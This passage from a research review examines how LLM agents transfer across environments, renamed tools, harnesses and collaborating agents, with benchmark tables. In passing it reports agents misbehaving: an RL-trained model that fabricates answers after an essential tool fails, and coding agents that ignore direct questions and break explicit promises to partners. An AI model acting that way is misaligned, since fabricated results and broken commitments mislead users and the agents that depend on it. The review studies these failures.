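| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training in one environment raised scores there by about 41 points on average and scores in other environments by 3.4 points. Of the 20 scores in other environments, 15 went up. But most of the gain in other environments was on BabyAI, where the untrained model already did well and an agent earns partial credit. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain in other environments was under 2 points.

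In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training carried over to harder tasks in the same environment far better than to a different environment. When they trained a model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points because, as the transcripts show, the trained model searched for the key details, whereas the untrained one pasted the whole request into the shop's search bar. But training in WebShop barely helped with SearchQA, so resemblance between two environments does not guarantee transfer in both directions. Xi and colleagues suggest that SearchQA and ALFWorld are hard to transfer to because they accept only exact actions and give little feedback. For example, ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

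The worst result was on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step, and WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on the list and then could not work out valid actions in WebShop. The results for their 3-billion-parameter model complicate this explanation. After the same training, its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Training in one environment can evidently reduce performance in others, but it is difficult to predict which ones.

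### Mistakes in unfamiliar environments

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts into eight types. In WebShop, agents trained in other environments forgot earlier results or repeated finished steps in 21.9% of their failures, compared with 4.3% for agents trained in WebShop. WebShop returns long pages of product information, and agents new to it seem to have trouble keeping track of the relevant details.

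Other mistakes made up a similar share of failures whether or not the agent had trained in the environment. In SearchQA, guessing an answer without searching properly accounted for 23.8% of failures for agents trained there and 21.2% for agents trained elsewhere. Overconfidence, in which an agent settles on an answer and stops checking, accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting. Agents fail less often in environments they trained in, so a similar share still means fewer such mistakes. But training in SearchQA did not reduce guessing more than it reduced other failures, which suggests that more training of the same kind would leave guessing as a leading cause of error.

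### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then another, trying all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training usually taught the model the new environment without erasing what it had learned in the first. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score hardly changed.

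There were exceptions. A model trained in TextCraft and then in SearchQA lost 9 points in TextCraft, and one trained in ALFWorld before BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model trained only in BabyAI.

In the three environments that neither round of training used, the published scores averaged 3.8 points above the untrained model's across all 20 pairs of training environments, hardly more than the 3.4-point gain from training in a single environment. Some pairs did much better. A model trained in ALFWorld and then SearchQA gained an average of 15 points in the other three, including 24 in WebShop. Other pairs scored below the untrained model, and most of those included BabyAI. Order also mattered. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0.

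Xi and colleagues also trained models on all five environments, either in sequence or mixed together, with comparable results overall. Mixed training did well in all five, which is useful to anyone who knows in advance where an agent will work. The experiment doesn't show whether variety helps in new environments, because the researchers didn't hold any out of training.

Two environments may be too few for a model to learn to handle new ones. The DIVE model was trained with hundreds of tools in tens of thousands of selections, so it could not succeed by memorising one routine. A model trained on one shop and one game can memorise a routine for each. This would reconcile the results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it, including the kind of training and the age of the model.

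### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

The title of Chu and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, summarizes a popular view that a model trained to imitate examples (SFT) learns the particular steps it sees, while a model rewarded for results (RL) learns what makes steps succeed. If this held for tool use, developers could rely on RL and worry less about training-data coverage.

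Lv and colleagues point out that the earlier work did not study tool use. To study it, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,000 simple tasks involving places and calculations, once with SFT and once with RL, using similar amounts of compute. Both versions scored close to perfect when nothing changed from training.

The SFT and RL models both got worse when the tools, the feedback or the requests changed. The SFT model tended to repeat sequences of calls from its training and to rely on familiar tool names. The RL model relied more on tool descriptions, but it was also the one that made up answers after an essential tool had failed. RL therefore improved generalisation to new tools but left the model weak at handling tool failures.

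Fang and colleagues' AppWorld results favour RL more clearly. One of their SFT baselines trains a model on its own successful attempts, so the data come from the same model and tasks as in RL, and only the training method differs. With the 9-billion-parameter model, this baseline solved 55.4% of tasks with seen apps and 40.1% of tasks with unseen ones. GRPO solved 70.8% and 61.2%, so its success rate also fell less on unseen apps. The 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

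On the film database that Gao and colleagues used, the type of training made no such difference. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69% without training, and all four methods lowered its score, to 65% and 68% after two kinds of SFT and 67% and 56% after two kinds of RL. The same methods raised its score on ToolHop by 11 to 17 points, with a form of SFT doing best, so whether training helped depended much more on the test than on the method.

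DIVE is the strongest evidence against the claim that SFT only memorises. SFT alone produced 16.2 of the 22.2 points that the model gained on unfamiliar benchmarks, which pure memorising could not do. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, RL in a single environment added 3.4 points in other environments. These figures come from different models and tests, so the gap between them means little. But they show that SFT on varied data can generalise well and that RL on narrow data can generalise poorly. RL often generalises better than SFT when both use the same narrow data, but it does not remove the need for varied data.

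### Larger models

Nearly all of these results come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers use these models because they can afford to train them repeatedly and know what they added to the training data. Companies that connect an agent to their own systems mostly use far larger models, which were trained on much more code and many more tools.

Some large models appear in these studies for comparison. Fang and colleagues gave four of them the AppWorld tasks without any further training:

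| Model (% of tasks solved) | Amazon and Gmail not needed | Amazon or Gmail needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 12.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.3 | 54.9 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.2 | 55.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the other apps | 70.8 | 61.2 | 9.7 |

Only the last model, the small one, had been trained on the other apps in this experiment, so the distinction between seen and unseen apps applies only to that model. Yet the four large models also scored lower on the Amazon and Gmail tasks, by 9.4 points on average, so those tasks are probably harder for every model. If so, difficulty could account for all of the small model's 9.7-point drop, and AppWorld gives little evidence that unfamiliar apps are themselves a problem. On Fang and colleagues' other benchmark, scores were higher on tasks that need unseen tools, which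 is hard to explain unless those tasks are easier.

The large models also did about as well with the ordinary apps as a small model that had trained on them. Similarly, on new tasks with DIVE's 373 tools, the model trained on DIVE data solved 42.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which had not trained on that data, solved 45.3% and 44.8%. General ability seems to substitute for a good deal of practice with specific tools. But Claude Sonnet 4 had written the tasks. Many of the tools are also public services, such as drug listings and databases of scientific papers, and the large models may well have read their documentation or code that uses them.

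Gemini 3 Pro solved 36.4% of Toolathlon tasks, the highest score among the large models that Chen and colleagues tested. The model dates from 2025, so its score is a poor guide to how current models perform. The score also doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar tools, because nobody outside Google knows which of the benchmark's 604 tools were in the training data. A developer could measure this by keeping some tools out of training, then testing the model on both those tools and familiar ones of equal difficulty. Outsiders can partly test the effect by writing new tools after a model's release, but these may work much like tools the model already knows.

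## Renamed tools, changed call formats and different harnesses

When a model fails with a new tool, the cause may be the unfamiliar tool or the difficulty of the task, because new tools are usually for new tasks. Researchers can separate these causes by renaming a tool the model already knows without changing what it does. Models trained on a narrow set of trajectories often fail this test, and they can do even worse when the whole harness changes. Training in several harnesses prevents much of this drop in performance, at least in open models small enough for researchers to train.

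### New names for the same actions

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of this test called PIPE. It changes only the names of the actions in 16 environments from two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentGym. One variant uses synonyms, so that `click` in the simulated shop WebShop becomes `press`, and the other uses meaningless symbols. The prompt still describes what every action does, so an agent that relies on the descriptions should do about as well as before.

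For an agent π and an environment E, whose renamed version is E′, the gap is

$$\Delta(\pi; E) = \mathrm{Score}(\pi; E) - \mathrm{Score}(\pi; E')$$

Gu and colleagues average the results of the two rewrites. They also measure the gap in models without this training to check whether the new names alone make the tasks harder, and in most environments they don't. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-14B before and after SFT on AgentGym's published trajectories.

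| Environment | Original names, before SFT | Original names, after SFT | New names, before SFT | New names, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 50.5 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 54.6 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 60.0 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 9.6 | 88.9 | 9.6 | 82.9 |
| Maze | 100.0 | 32.0 | 100.0 | 22.0 |

In ALFWorld, training raised the score by 4.5 points with the original names and lowered it by 7 points with the new ones, so the gap between them grew from 3.5 points to 15. A developer who tested only the original names would have concluded that the training had worked. All four models that Gu and colleagues trained had gaps of 14 to 24 points in ALFWorld, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

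In the transcripts, a trained agent kept writing `go to` after the command was renamed `navigate to`, despite repeated messages that the action was invalid. Untrained agents almost never used the old names.

The other rows are more mixed. About a third of the gain in SciWorld remained after the renaming, as did over nine-tenths of the gain in WebShop. In Maze, SFT lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 68 points under the original names, so renaming did not cause most of the harm there.

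WebShop results were the opposite for AgentLM, an older family of Llama 2 models trained on trajectories from AgentBench. The 13-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 61.2 in AgentBench's WebShop with the original names, but under 5 with either set of new names. The dependence on names therefore can't come from the shopping task alone. The two experiments used different starting models and different trajectories, and either could explain the difference in results.

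GPT-5-mini's results are harder to explain. In the same version of WebShop, it scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.25 with symbols. In AgentGym's version, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either synonyms or symbols. The older GPT-3.5 did better with the new names in AgentBench's version, so the new names didn't make the task harder for every model. OpenAI does not disclose whether GPT-5-mini was trained on WebShop, which has been a public benchmark since 2022. In most of AgentGym's other environments, renaming lowered GPT-5-mini's score only slightly or not at all.

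The February preprint of *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, by Gu and colleagues, concludes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories "inherently induces" shortcuts tied to the interface. The version at ICML, a machine learning conference, makes the weaker claims that such training "can amplify" reliance on familiar names and that agents degrade sharply "in several environments". The milder wording fits the results better.

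### Preferring a name and depending on it

A gap doesn't show whether an agent prefers the old names when it has a choice. To measure this, Gu and colleagues made every action available under both its original name and a synonym, with identical effects. They then counted how often the agent used each. If an agent uses original names a_k times and synonyms b_k times in task k, its *Interface Reliance* over K tasks is

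$$\mathrm{IR} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k+\alpha}{b_k+\alpha}\right)^{1/K}$$

The constant α, here 1, keeps the ratio finite when an agent never uses one of the names. Suppose an agent uses original names nine times and synonyms once in one task, then uses each four times in another. The two ratios are 10/2 = 5 and 5/5 = 1, and their geometric mean gives an IR of about 2.2. An IR of 1 means no preference. Because agents may favour whichever name the prompt lists first, Gu and colleagues ran every test twice with the order reversed and averaged the counts.

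Training often raised the IR. In ALFWorld, the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM had an IR of 15.5, compared with 0.96 and 1.23 for two models without the training. In SciWorld, SFT raised Qwen3-14B's IR from 0.79 to 3.94.

But Interface Reliance and the gap don't always rise together. The same AgentLM had an IR of exactly 1.00 in WebShop, but lost nearly all of its score there when the original names were removed. Qwen3-14B's IR in ALFWorld was only 1.13 after SFT, despite its 15-point gap. An agent can evidently use the original and new names about equally often when both work, yet fail when only the new ones do. Since a real tool normally has one name, the gap is the better indicator of how an agent will handle an unfamiliar interface.

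How well a model handles renamed tools also depends on the amount of training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the AgentBench trajectories and tested it after each pass. On database tasks, the early passes raised the score under the original names and lowered it under the new ones. Later passes recovered much of the loss, but the recovery was weaker on operating-system tasks. A developer who stops training when the score under the original names looks good may therefore choose one of the versions that handle new names less well.

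### Choosing names that the model expects

If a model has trouble with a tool's name, a developer can rename the tool instead of changing the model. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called PA-Tool in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*. They noticed that small models often call plausible tools that don't exist. For example, a model offered `get_user_id` may write `get_customer_id`. They suspect the model is using names that were common in its pretraining data.

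PA-Tool gives the model a description of a tool and asks it to propose a name, 32 times over. It then looks for the name around which the proposals cluster. For a proposed name s_i, the "peakedness" score counts the other proposals that are nearly the same:

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}\left[d(s_i,s_j)\le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right]$$

Here d is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and ℓ_max is the length of the longest proposal. If the longest proposal has 15 characters, two names count as similar when they differ by at most three edits. `get_user_id` and `get_customer_id` differ by four, so they would not count as similar. PA-Tool adopts the highest-scoring name and repeats the process for the tool's parameters. The harness uses a table to translate the new names back into the old ones, and the model needs no training.

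PA-Tool draws on research into whether a test was in a model's training data. Models tend to produce nearly the same output every time when the text appeared often in training. Some methods measure this consistency using token probabilities, which many commercial models do not reveal. PA-Tool compares the complete names a model generates, so it works with any model that a developer can query.

Lee and colleagues tested four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. MetaTool, one of their two benchmarks, checks whether a model can choose between similar tools, match a tool to a user's situation, recognise when no tool is suitable and choose several tools at once.

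| Accuracy on MetaTool (%) | Similar tools | User's situation | No suitable tool | Several tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, original names | 61.5 | 73.9 | 53.5 | 78.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, model's single most likely name | 64.6 | 72.9 | 51.5 | 78.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, PA-Tool | 70.4 | 79.9 | 66.0 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original names | 48.7 | 55.3 | 83.6 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, model's single most likely name | 49.1 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 63.4 |
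| Qwen2.5-3B, PA-Tool | 50.0 | 58.8 | 86.2 | 72.6 |

Calls to nonexistent tools fell by 80%, while other kinds of error fell by 19 to 24%, so the method mostly fixes the mistake it was designed for. Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse at choosing several tools. The method also did little to improve arguments. On the other benchmark, RoTBench, Llama3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right tool in single-turn tasks rose from 58.1% to 68.6%, but its accuracy at identifying parameters rose by only one point.

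It is less certain whether familiarity explains these gains. When a model repeatedly proposes the same name for a tool, it may have seen that name often in pretraining, or the name may just describe the tool well. A clear name would help even a model or a human that had never seen it before. Lee and colleagues infer familiarity from the model's output and do not check it against pretraining data. The distinction doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a small model to call the right tool.

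### Invented fields in an edit tool

Even a model that picks the right tool and understands it can get the format wrong. In July 2026 Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, described such a failure in Pi, a coding harness. Pi's edit tool takes a file path and a list of edits, and each edit has a field for the old text and another for the new. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote edits like this one:

```json
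{"oldText": "...", "newText": "...", "requireUnique": true}
```

Pi's schema has no `requireUnique` field, so Pi rejected the call and prompted the model to retry. Other calls contained `matchCase`, `in_file`, `oldText2` and more than a dozen other invented fields. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte. Claude Sonnet 5 made the same kind of mistake, but none of Anthropic's older models did.

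The failure never occurred when a fresh session began with a request to edit a file. It appeared in longer sessions, after the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and composed an edit of several lines. When Ronacher continued one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's edit calls failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and switching on strict mode, which appears to exclude tokens the schema forbids during sampling, eliminated the failures.

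Ronacher hypothesises that this behaviour comes from training. Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, has a flatter edit tool that takes an old string, a new string and one optional setting. Claude Code also silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. If Anthropic trained the newer models with RL in Claude Code or something close to it, a call with a stray field would still have completed the edit and earned the reward. The models would have learned that an edit may take one extra field, and because Pi has no name for that familiar field, they would make one up.

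This would explain, among other details, why the invented names vary and why older models are unaffected. It also fits Anthropic's advice that Claude is more reliable with tools whose exact signatures were in its training. But nobody outside Anthropic can inspect that training, and the 20% figure comes from a single session. Long pieces of escaped text inside nested JSON are also awkward for any model to write, although the older Claude models managed it. Giving Opus 4.8 the same session with a flat edit tool that rejects unknown fields would test the hypothesis. If training on Claude Code's format is the cause, most of the invented fields should disappear.

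The episode matters because the models involved are strong. When Opus 4.5 came out, Ronacher found that it adapted very well to other edit tools and expected newer models to become more flexible. The newer models seem better at solving the task but worse at following this schema. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen3.5-397B, a very large open model used as a teacher, which occasionally called tools that the harness did not offer.

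### From one harness to another

Changing the harness alters many things besides tool names, including the standing instructions and the handling of long contexts. Peng and colleagues measured the combined effect of these changes using OpenHands, which has a full set of tools and structured output, and mini-swe-agent, which offers little beyond a command line, file editing and a way to submit the answer.

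One study collected 12,000 successful trajectories in each of two harnesses, using the same teacher and the same source of tasks. It then fine-tuned separate copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the two sets and tested both models in both harnesses.

| Training harness | Solved in mini-swe-agent (%) | Solved in OpenHands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

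All the models were tested on SWE-bench Verified, so the bugs were equally hard in both harnesses. Each model lost around half or more of its score when it changed harness. In OpenHands, the model solved 22.0% of the tasks before training and 19.0% after training on 12,000 examples of successful software repair in mini-swe-agent.

The model had probably still learned something about repairing software. Peng and colleagues' full training set has 107,000 trajectories, about 11% from OpenHands and the rest from mini-swe-agent. The model trained on all of them solved 64.3% of tasks in mini-swe-agent and 62.1% in OpenHands, almost 9 points more than the model trained on OpenHands trajectories alone. The larger set also had more tasks, a second teacher and useful parts of failed attempts, all of which could have contributed to the gain, but most of what it added was practice in mini-swe-agent.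 Most likely, a modest number of OpenHands examples taught the model the format, and it could then use in OpenHands what it had learned in mini-swe-agent.

Models from other groups depended on their harnesses even more. Scale-SWE solved 64.0% of tasks in its own harness but produced malformed calls in every other harness that Peng and colleagues tried. OpenSWE-32B solved 62.4% in its own harness, 54.9% in mini-swe-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI, which none of the three models had trained with. Peng and colleagues' model solved 45.0% in Kimi-CLI. The models also differ in their base models and data, so this comparison isolates the effect of the harness less well than the matrix does. Still, all three had scored between 62% and 64% in their usual conditions, so a single leaderboard score can be a poor guide to how a model performs in other harnesses.

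The result was milder for everyday office work, such as answering email and updating support tickets. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with SFT and then RL, using either one harness or three. ZeroClaw is a light version of OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and Codex is OpenAI's coding harness.

| Trained in | ZeroClaw (% solved) | OpenClaw (% solved) | Codex (% solved) |
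|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points there, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, so only a quarter to a third of the gain carried over to the unfamiliar harnesses. Training in all three raised the OpenClaw and Codex scores much more, but the model had then practiced in both. It also scored slightly higher in ZeroClaw (first column) than the model trained only there, so spreading the training over three harnesses had no visible downside.

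In the first row, the untrained model solved nearly three times as many tasks in ZeroClaw as in OpenClaw. ZeroClaw lets a developer register the benchmark's tools directly, while in OpenClaw and Codex the model had to learn about them from instruction files. A user of this model would gain more by moving from Codex to ZeroClaw than by training the model in ZeroClaw.

### Making a model practise in many harnesses

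Some developers already train models in several harnesses. KwaiKAT, for example, used at least five for KAT-Coder-V2.5. Testing whether this prepares a model for harnesses it wasn't trained in requires a comparison with single-harness training on the same tasks. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison.

They divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, tool interface, presentation of results, context management and workflow. They wrote three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tool interface gives the tools new but sensible names, and another replaces their names with opaque identifiers, much as PIPE does. Both also add decoy tools that do nothing.

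Training in all 243 harnesses would leave little practice in each, so Bai and colleagues chose 18. They chose them so that, for any two of the five parts, each of the nine possible pairings of versions occurs in exactly two of the 18. They trained Qwen3 models with RL on a pool of 13,500 workspace tasks, with each task appearing in two similar harnesses. The single-harness models had a matching training budget. The scores below are for models trained with GRPO, averaged over three benchmarks of office and computer work.

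| Model and training | 18 new combinations (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| 4B, one harness | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| 4B, 18 harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| 30B, untrained | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| 30B, one harness | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| 30B, 18 harnesses | 44.4 | 41.2 |

The new combinations are a fairly easy test for the models trained in 18 harnesses, because they had already practised with every version of every part, though never in those arrangements. Claude Code is a better test, because another company built it and none of the models had trained in it. In Claude Code, training in 18 harnesses rather than one raised the score by 8.7 points for the smaller model and 5.8 for the larger. On one of the three benchmarks, Bai and colleagues also tested both versions of the larger model in the harness that the single-harness version had trained in. They scored 59.6 and 59.8,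 so training in 18 harnesses made almost no difference there.

Training in more harnesses did not always raise the score. On the same benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.3 on the new combinations after training in one harness, about 48.8 after three and 52.8 after the chosen 18. With 18 harnesses picked at random it scored 47.9, no better than with the three, which between them contained every version of every part. With all 243, it scored lower than with the chosen 18 for the same amount of practice, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. The model seems to need enough practice with each kind of variation to learn from it.

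Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-S*, aimed to improve a model in one base harness. As a baseline, they mixed other harnesses into the training, and found that this can lower the model's score. On AppWorld's simulated apps, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 49.0% of tasks after ordinary GRPO in the base harness, but 46.7% when some of the training took place in Claude Code. On SWE-Gym, a collection of software repairs, the same mixture raised the score from 22.5% to 23.3%. These differences are small, but the larger model they tested showed the same pattern.

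Their own method, Harness-S, uses other harnesses only when the base one fails. It first creates a pool of variants by diagnosing failed attempts and editing the harness to address one group of causes at a time. An edit typically fixes some failures and causes others, so no single variant is best for every task. During training, the model attempts each task several times in the base harness. If every attempt fails, GRPO gets no learning signal, so Harness-S has the same model try again in several variants that seem suited to the task and trains it on those attempts instead. Zhang and colleagues report that the model then does substantially better in the base harness than one trained there with ordinary GRPO, and that the improvement persists in harnesses it has not seen. Varying the harness can therefore give a model temporary help with a task, as well as making it more flexible.

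### An experiment with almost no gain

*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study, is much less encouraging. The researchers collected attempts at 183 repair tasks in four harnesses (Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent). They trained an SFT version of Qwen3-8B on these with RL, then tested it in the same four harnesses and in a simple fifth one held out of training.

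Training a model in several harnesses raises the question of how to compare rewards across them. Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds in one harness and fails in another. If GRPO compares attempts only within a harness, the model learns nothing from the task, because all the attempts being compared have the same reward. Comparing attempts across both harnesses gives the model a training signal, but that signal may partly reflect that one harness is easier than the other.

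The choice between separate comparison and pooling made very little difference. In the four training harnesses, RL added 0.48 percentage points with separate comparison and 0.77 with pooling. In the fifth harness, the estimated changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, respectively. None of these four changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The choice of harness made a far larger difference. Averaged over the versions of the model, the solve rate ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

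RL also barely changed how often the model took each kind of step. Le and colleagues sorted its steps into categories such as searching, editing and testing, and compared how often each occurred. Switching harness changed these proportions at least 59 times as much as RL did, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

Le and colleagues did not train a model in a single harness for comparison, so their result can't be set directly against Bai and colleagues' or used to determine whether training in four harnesses is better than training in one. This particular course of RL achieved little in any harness tested, including those used in training.

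### Strength, breadth or the choice of measure

The way the models practised seems to explain the disagreement better than any difference between the models themselves. Bai and colleagues' model made fresh attempts throughout training, on tasks from a pool of 13,500, while Le and colleagues replayed a fixed set of attempts at 183 tasks. Model strength may also have mattered, because Qwen3-8B solved about 6% of the repair tasks in Le and colleagues' study and so had few successes to learn from. Size can't be the whole reason, though, since Bai and colleagues got large gains from a model half as big. The two studies also used different kinds of task, which could account for some of the disagreement.

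The choice of harness may matter less for the strongest models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compares strong models in different harnesses and finds little difference between the harnesses. In Peng and colleagues' matrix, by contrast, a model that solved 57.9% of tasks in one harness solved 19.0% in another, so a model that has practised in only one setting can be competent at a task and still do much worse at it elsewhere. Strong commercial models have probably practised in many settings. If they cope well with a new harness, it could be because of general ability, wide training coverage or both, and outsiders can't tell which. If Ronacher's account of the cause is right, his observation suggests that ability alone is not enough.

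The evidence that breadth of training matters is stronger. Bai and colleagues varied breadth while holding the tasks and budget equal, and the benefit extended to another company's harness. In Peng and colleagues' full model, a small share of OpenHands examples nearly closed the gap between the two harnesses, which also suggests that breadth helps. Chen and colleagues' results on varied toolsets are consistent with this. None of these studies trained a model as large as those the leading companies sell.

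Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure transfer. Yu and colleagues' ZeroClaw model improved on the untrained model both in ZeroClaw, the harness it was trained in, and in OpenClaw. It solved 46.0% of tasks in ZeroClaw and 14.7% in OpenClaw, but the untrained model had already scored 21 points lower in OpenClaw than in ZeroClaw. The mini-swe-agent model in Peng and colleagues' matrix did not improve in OpenHands at all, so the two results still differ when each model is compared with its own starting point. ZeroClaw is similar to OpenClaw, which may explain why some of the skill transferred, but the model's gain in Codex was slightly larger. The ZeroClaw model was also trained on far fewer examples, followed by RL. Either difference could have made it less dependent on one format, but neither study tested this.

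Success rates can also hide format problems entirely. When Pi rejected a call with an invented field, the model received an error message and could try again. If the retry worked, a benchmark that counts only finished tasks would record a success, although the user had paid for the failed call and waited for the second one. The same benchmark would count an agent as unable to do household chores if it kept writing `go to` until its turns ran out. To measure the problems a new interface causes, a test has to count rejected calls as well as finished tasks.

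## How well models work with other agents

A model working with a new agent has no schema describing it, so the model has to find out from the conversation what information that agent has, how it uses terms and whether it will follow a plan. In most experiments, models do worse in pairs or teams than alone, including some of the strongest models of 2026. Better instructions, or putting one agent in charge of the outcome, often recover much of the loss, so missing training data is only one of several possible causes.

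### One maze, three tests

Two agents may fail at a task because neither can do it, the information is awkwardly split up, or they work together badly. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by testing 32 models on the same kind of maze under three conditions.

| What the model has | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| The whole map, working alone | Solving the task |
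| Two copies of the map, each missing a different half of the cells, working alone | Solving it from split information |
| One of those copies, with a partner that has the other | Solving it with a partner |

The mazes had six rows and six columns, with walls in about 30% of the cells. Partners had to agree on every move and could make only one move at a time, for up to 50 turns. They had no set format or protocol. Another model read each transcript and extracted the agreed route, which the researchers checked under many possible coordinate systems so that an unusual notation would not count against a pair. If a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position, the score is

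$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

A pair that stops two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and one that moves away from the goal can score below zero.

Half the models were nearly perfect when given the whole map. About a third got significantly worse when the map was split in two, and almost all got worse when working with a copy of themselves. A weaker partner can't explain that last drop, because both partners were the same model.

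However, the paired condition also changed how models planned the route. A model working alone could propose a whole route and review it, while a pair had to agree on one move at a time. If a pair got each move right 97% of the time, it would complete an eight-step route without a mistake only 78% of the time. Testing a single model under the same one-move rule would have shown how much of the drop comes from the rule.

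Some of the failures were clearly due to miscommunication. In one transcript, two copies of Grok 3 described cells by coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so the mismatch wasn't apparent at first, but after that the two copies used coordinates such as (1,2) for different cells.

The drop was especially large in distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model. GPT-5-nano did far worse in pairs than GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Davidson and colleagues suspect that distillation loses more than rare knowledge. The larger drop would fit the coverage hypothesis if the imitated examples are mostly solo work, but the companies do not publish those examples. Distilled models are also small, but size alone may not explain the drop, because Grok 3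 mini, which is reportedly not distilled, did better in pairs than the full Grok 3.

### The opening message

When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. In the sample transcripts, o3 opened by setting a coordinate system, describing its half of the map, asking for the missing cells and proposing what to do next. GPT-4.1-mini opened by explaining what the symbols meant and left everything else undecided. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its looser style and planned only the next step.

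Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weak model took over. This substantially improved the weak pair's score, although o3 had seen only half the map and could not have given away the route. When o3 instead joined partway through, it helped less the longer the weak models had been talking.

GPT-4.1-mini could evidently follow a good convention but did not set one up. Training examples or two sentences in a prompt might teach it to do so, but the experiment does not show which would work better.

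### Newer models and shared code

The models in the maze study date from 2025 or earlier. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the task in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map, but when two copies each had half the map and exchanged their full responses, their success rate was close to zero. The rules were stricter than in the original study, because a pair succeeded only if it got every move right. The result shows that the gap persists in a newer small model, but not how the largest models of 2026 would do.

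Models show a similar gap in coding. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same lines, so the agents have to agree on who changes what. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed both features in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did all the work. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty, probably because a single agent solves nearly all of the easy tasks and few of the hard ones.

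A single agent never has to merge its work with anyone else's, but merging can't be the main obstacle for agents working together. Exchanging messages greatly reduced their merge conflicts without raising their success rate. In the transcripts, agents ignored direct questions, broke explicit promises and duplicated work despite warnings.

*The Specification Gap* (2026) found that splitting a coding task between two agents lowered scores by an average of 31.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 32.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper cites these similar drops as evidence that the problem does not depend on a model's capability. But the two models scored almost the same when working alone, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would collaborate better.

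### Facts that nobody mentions

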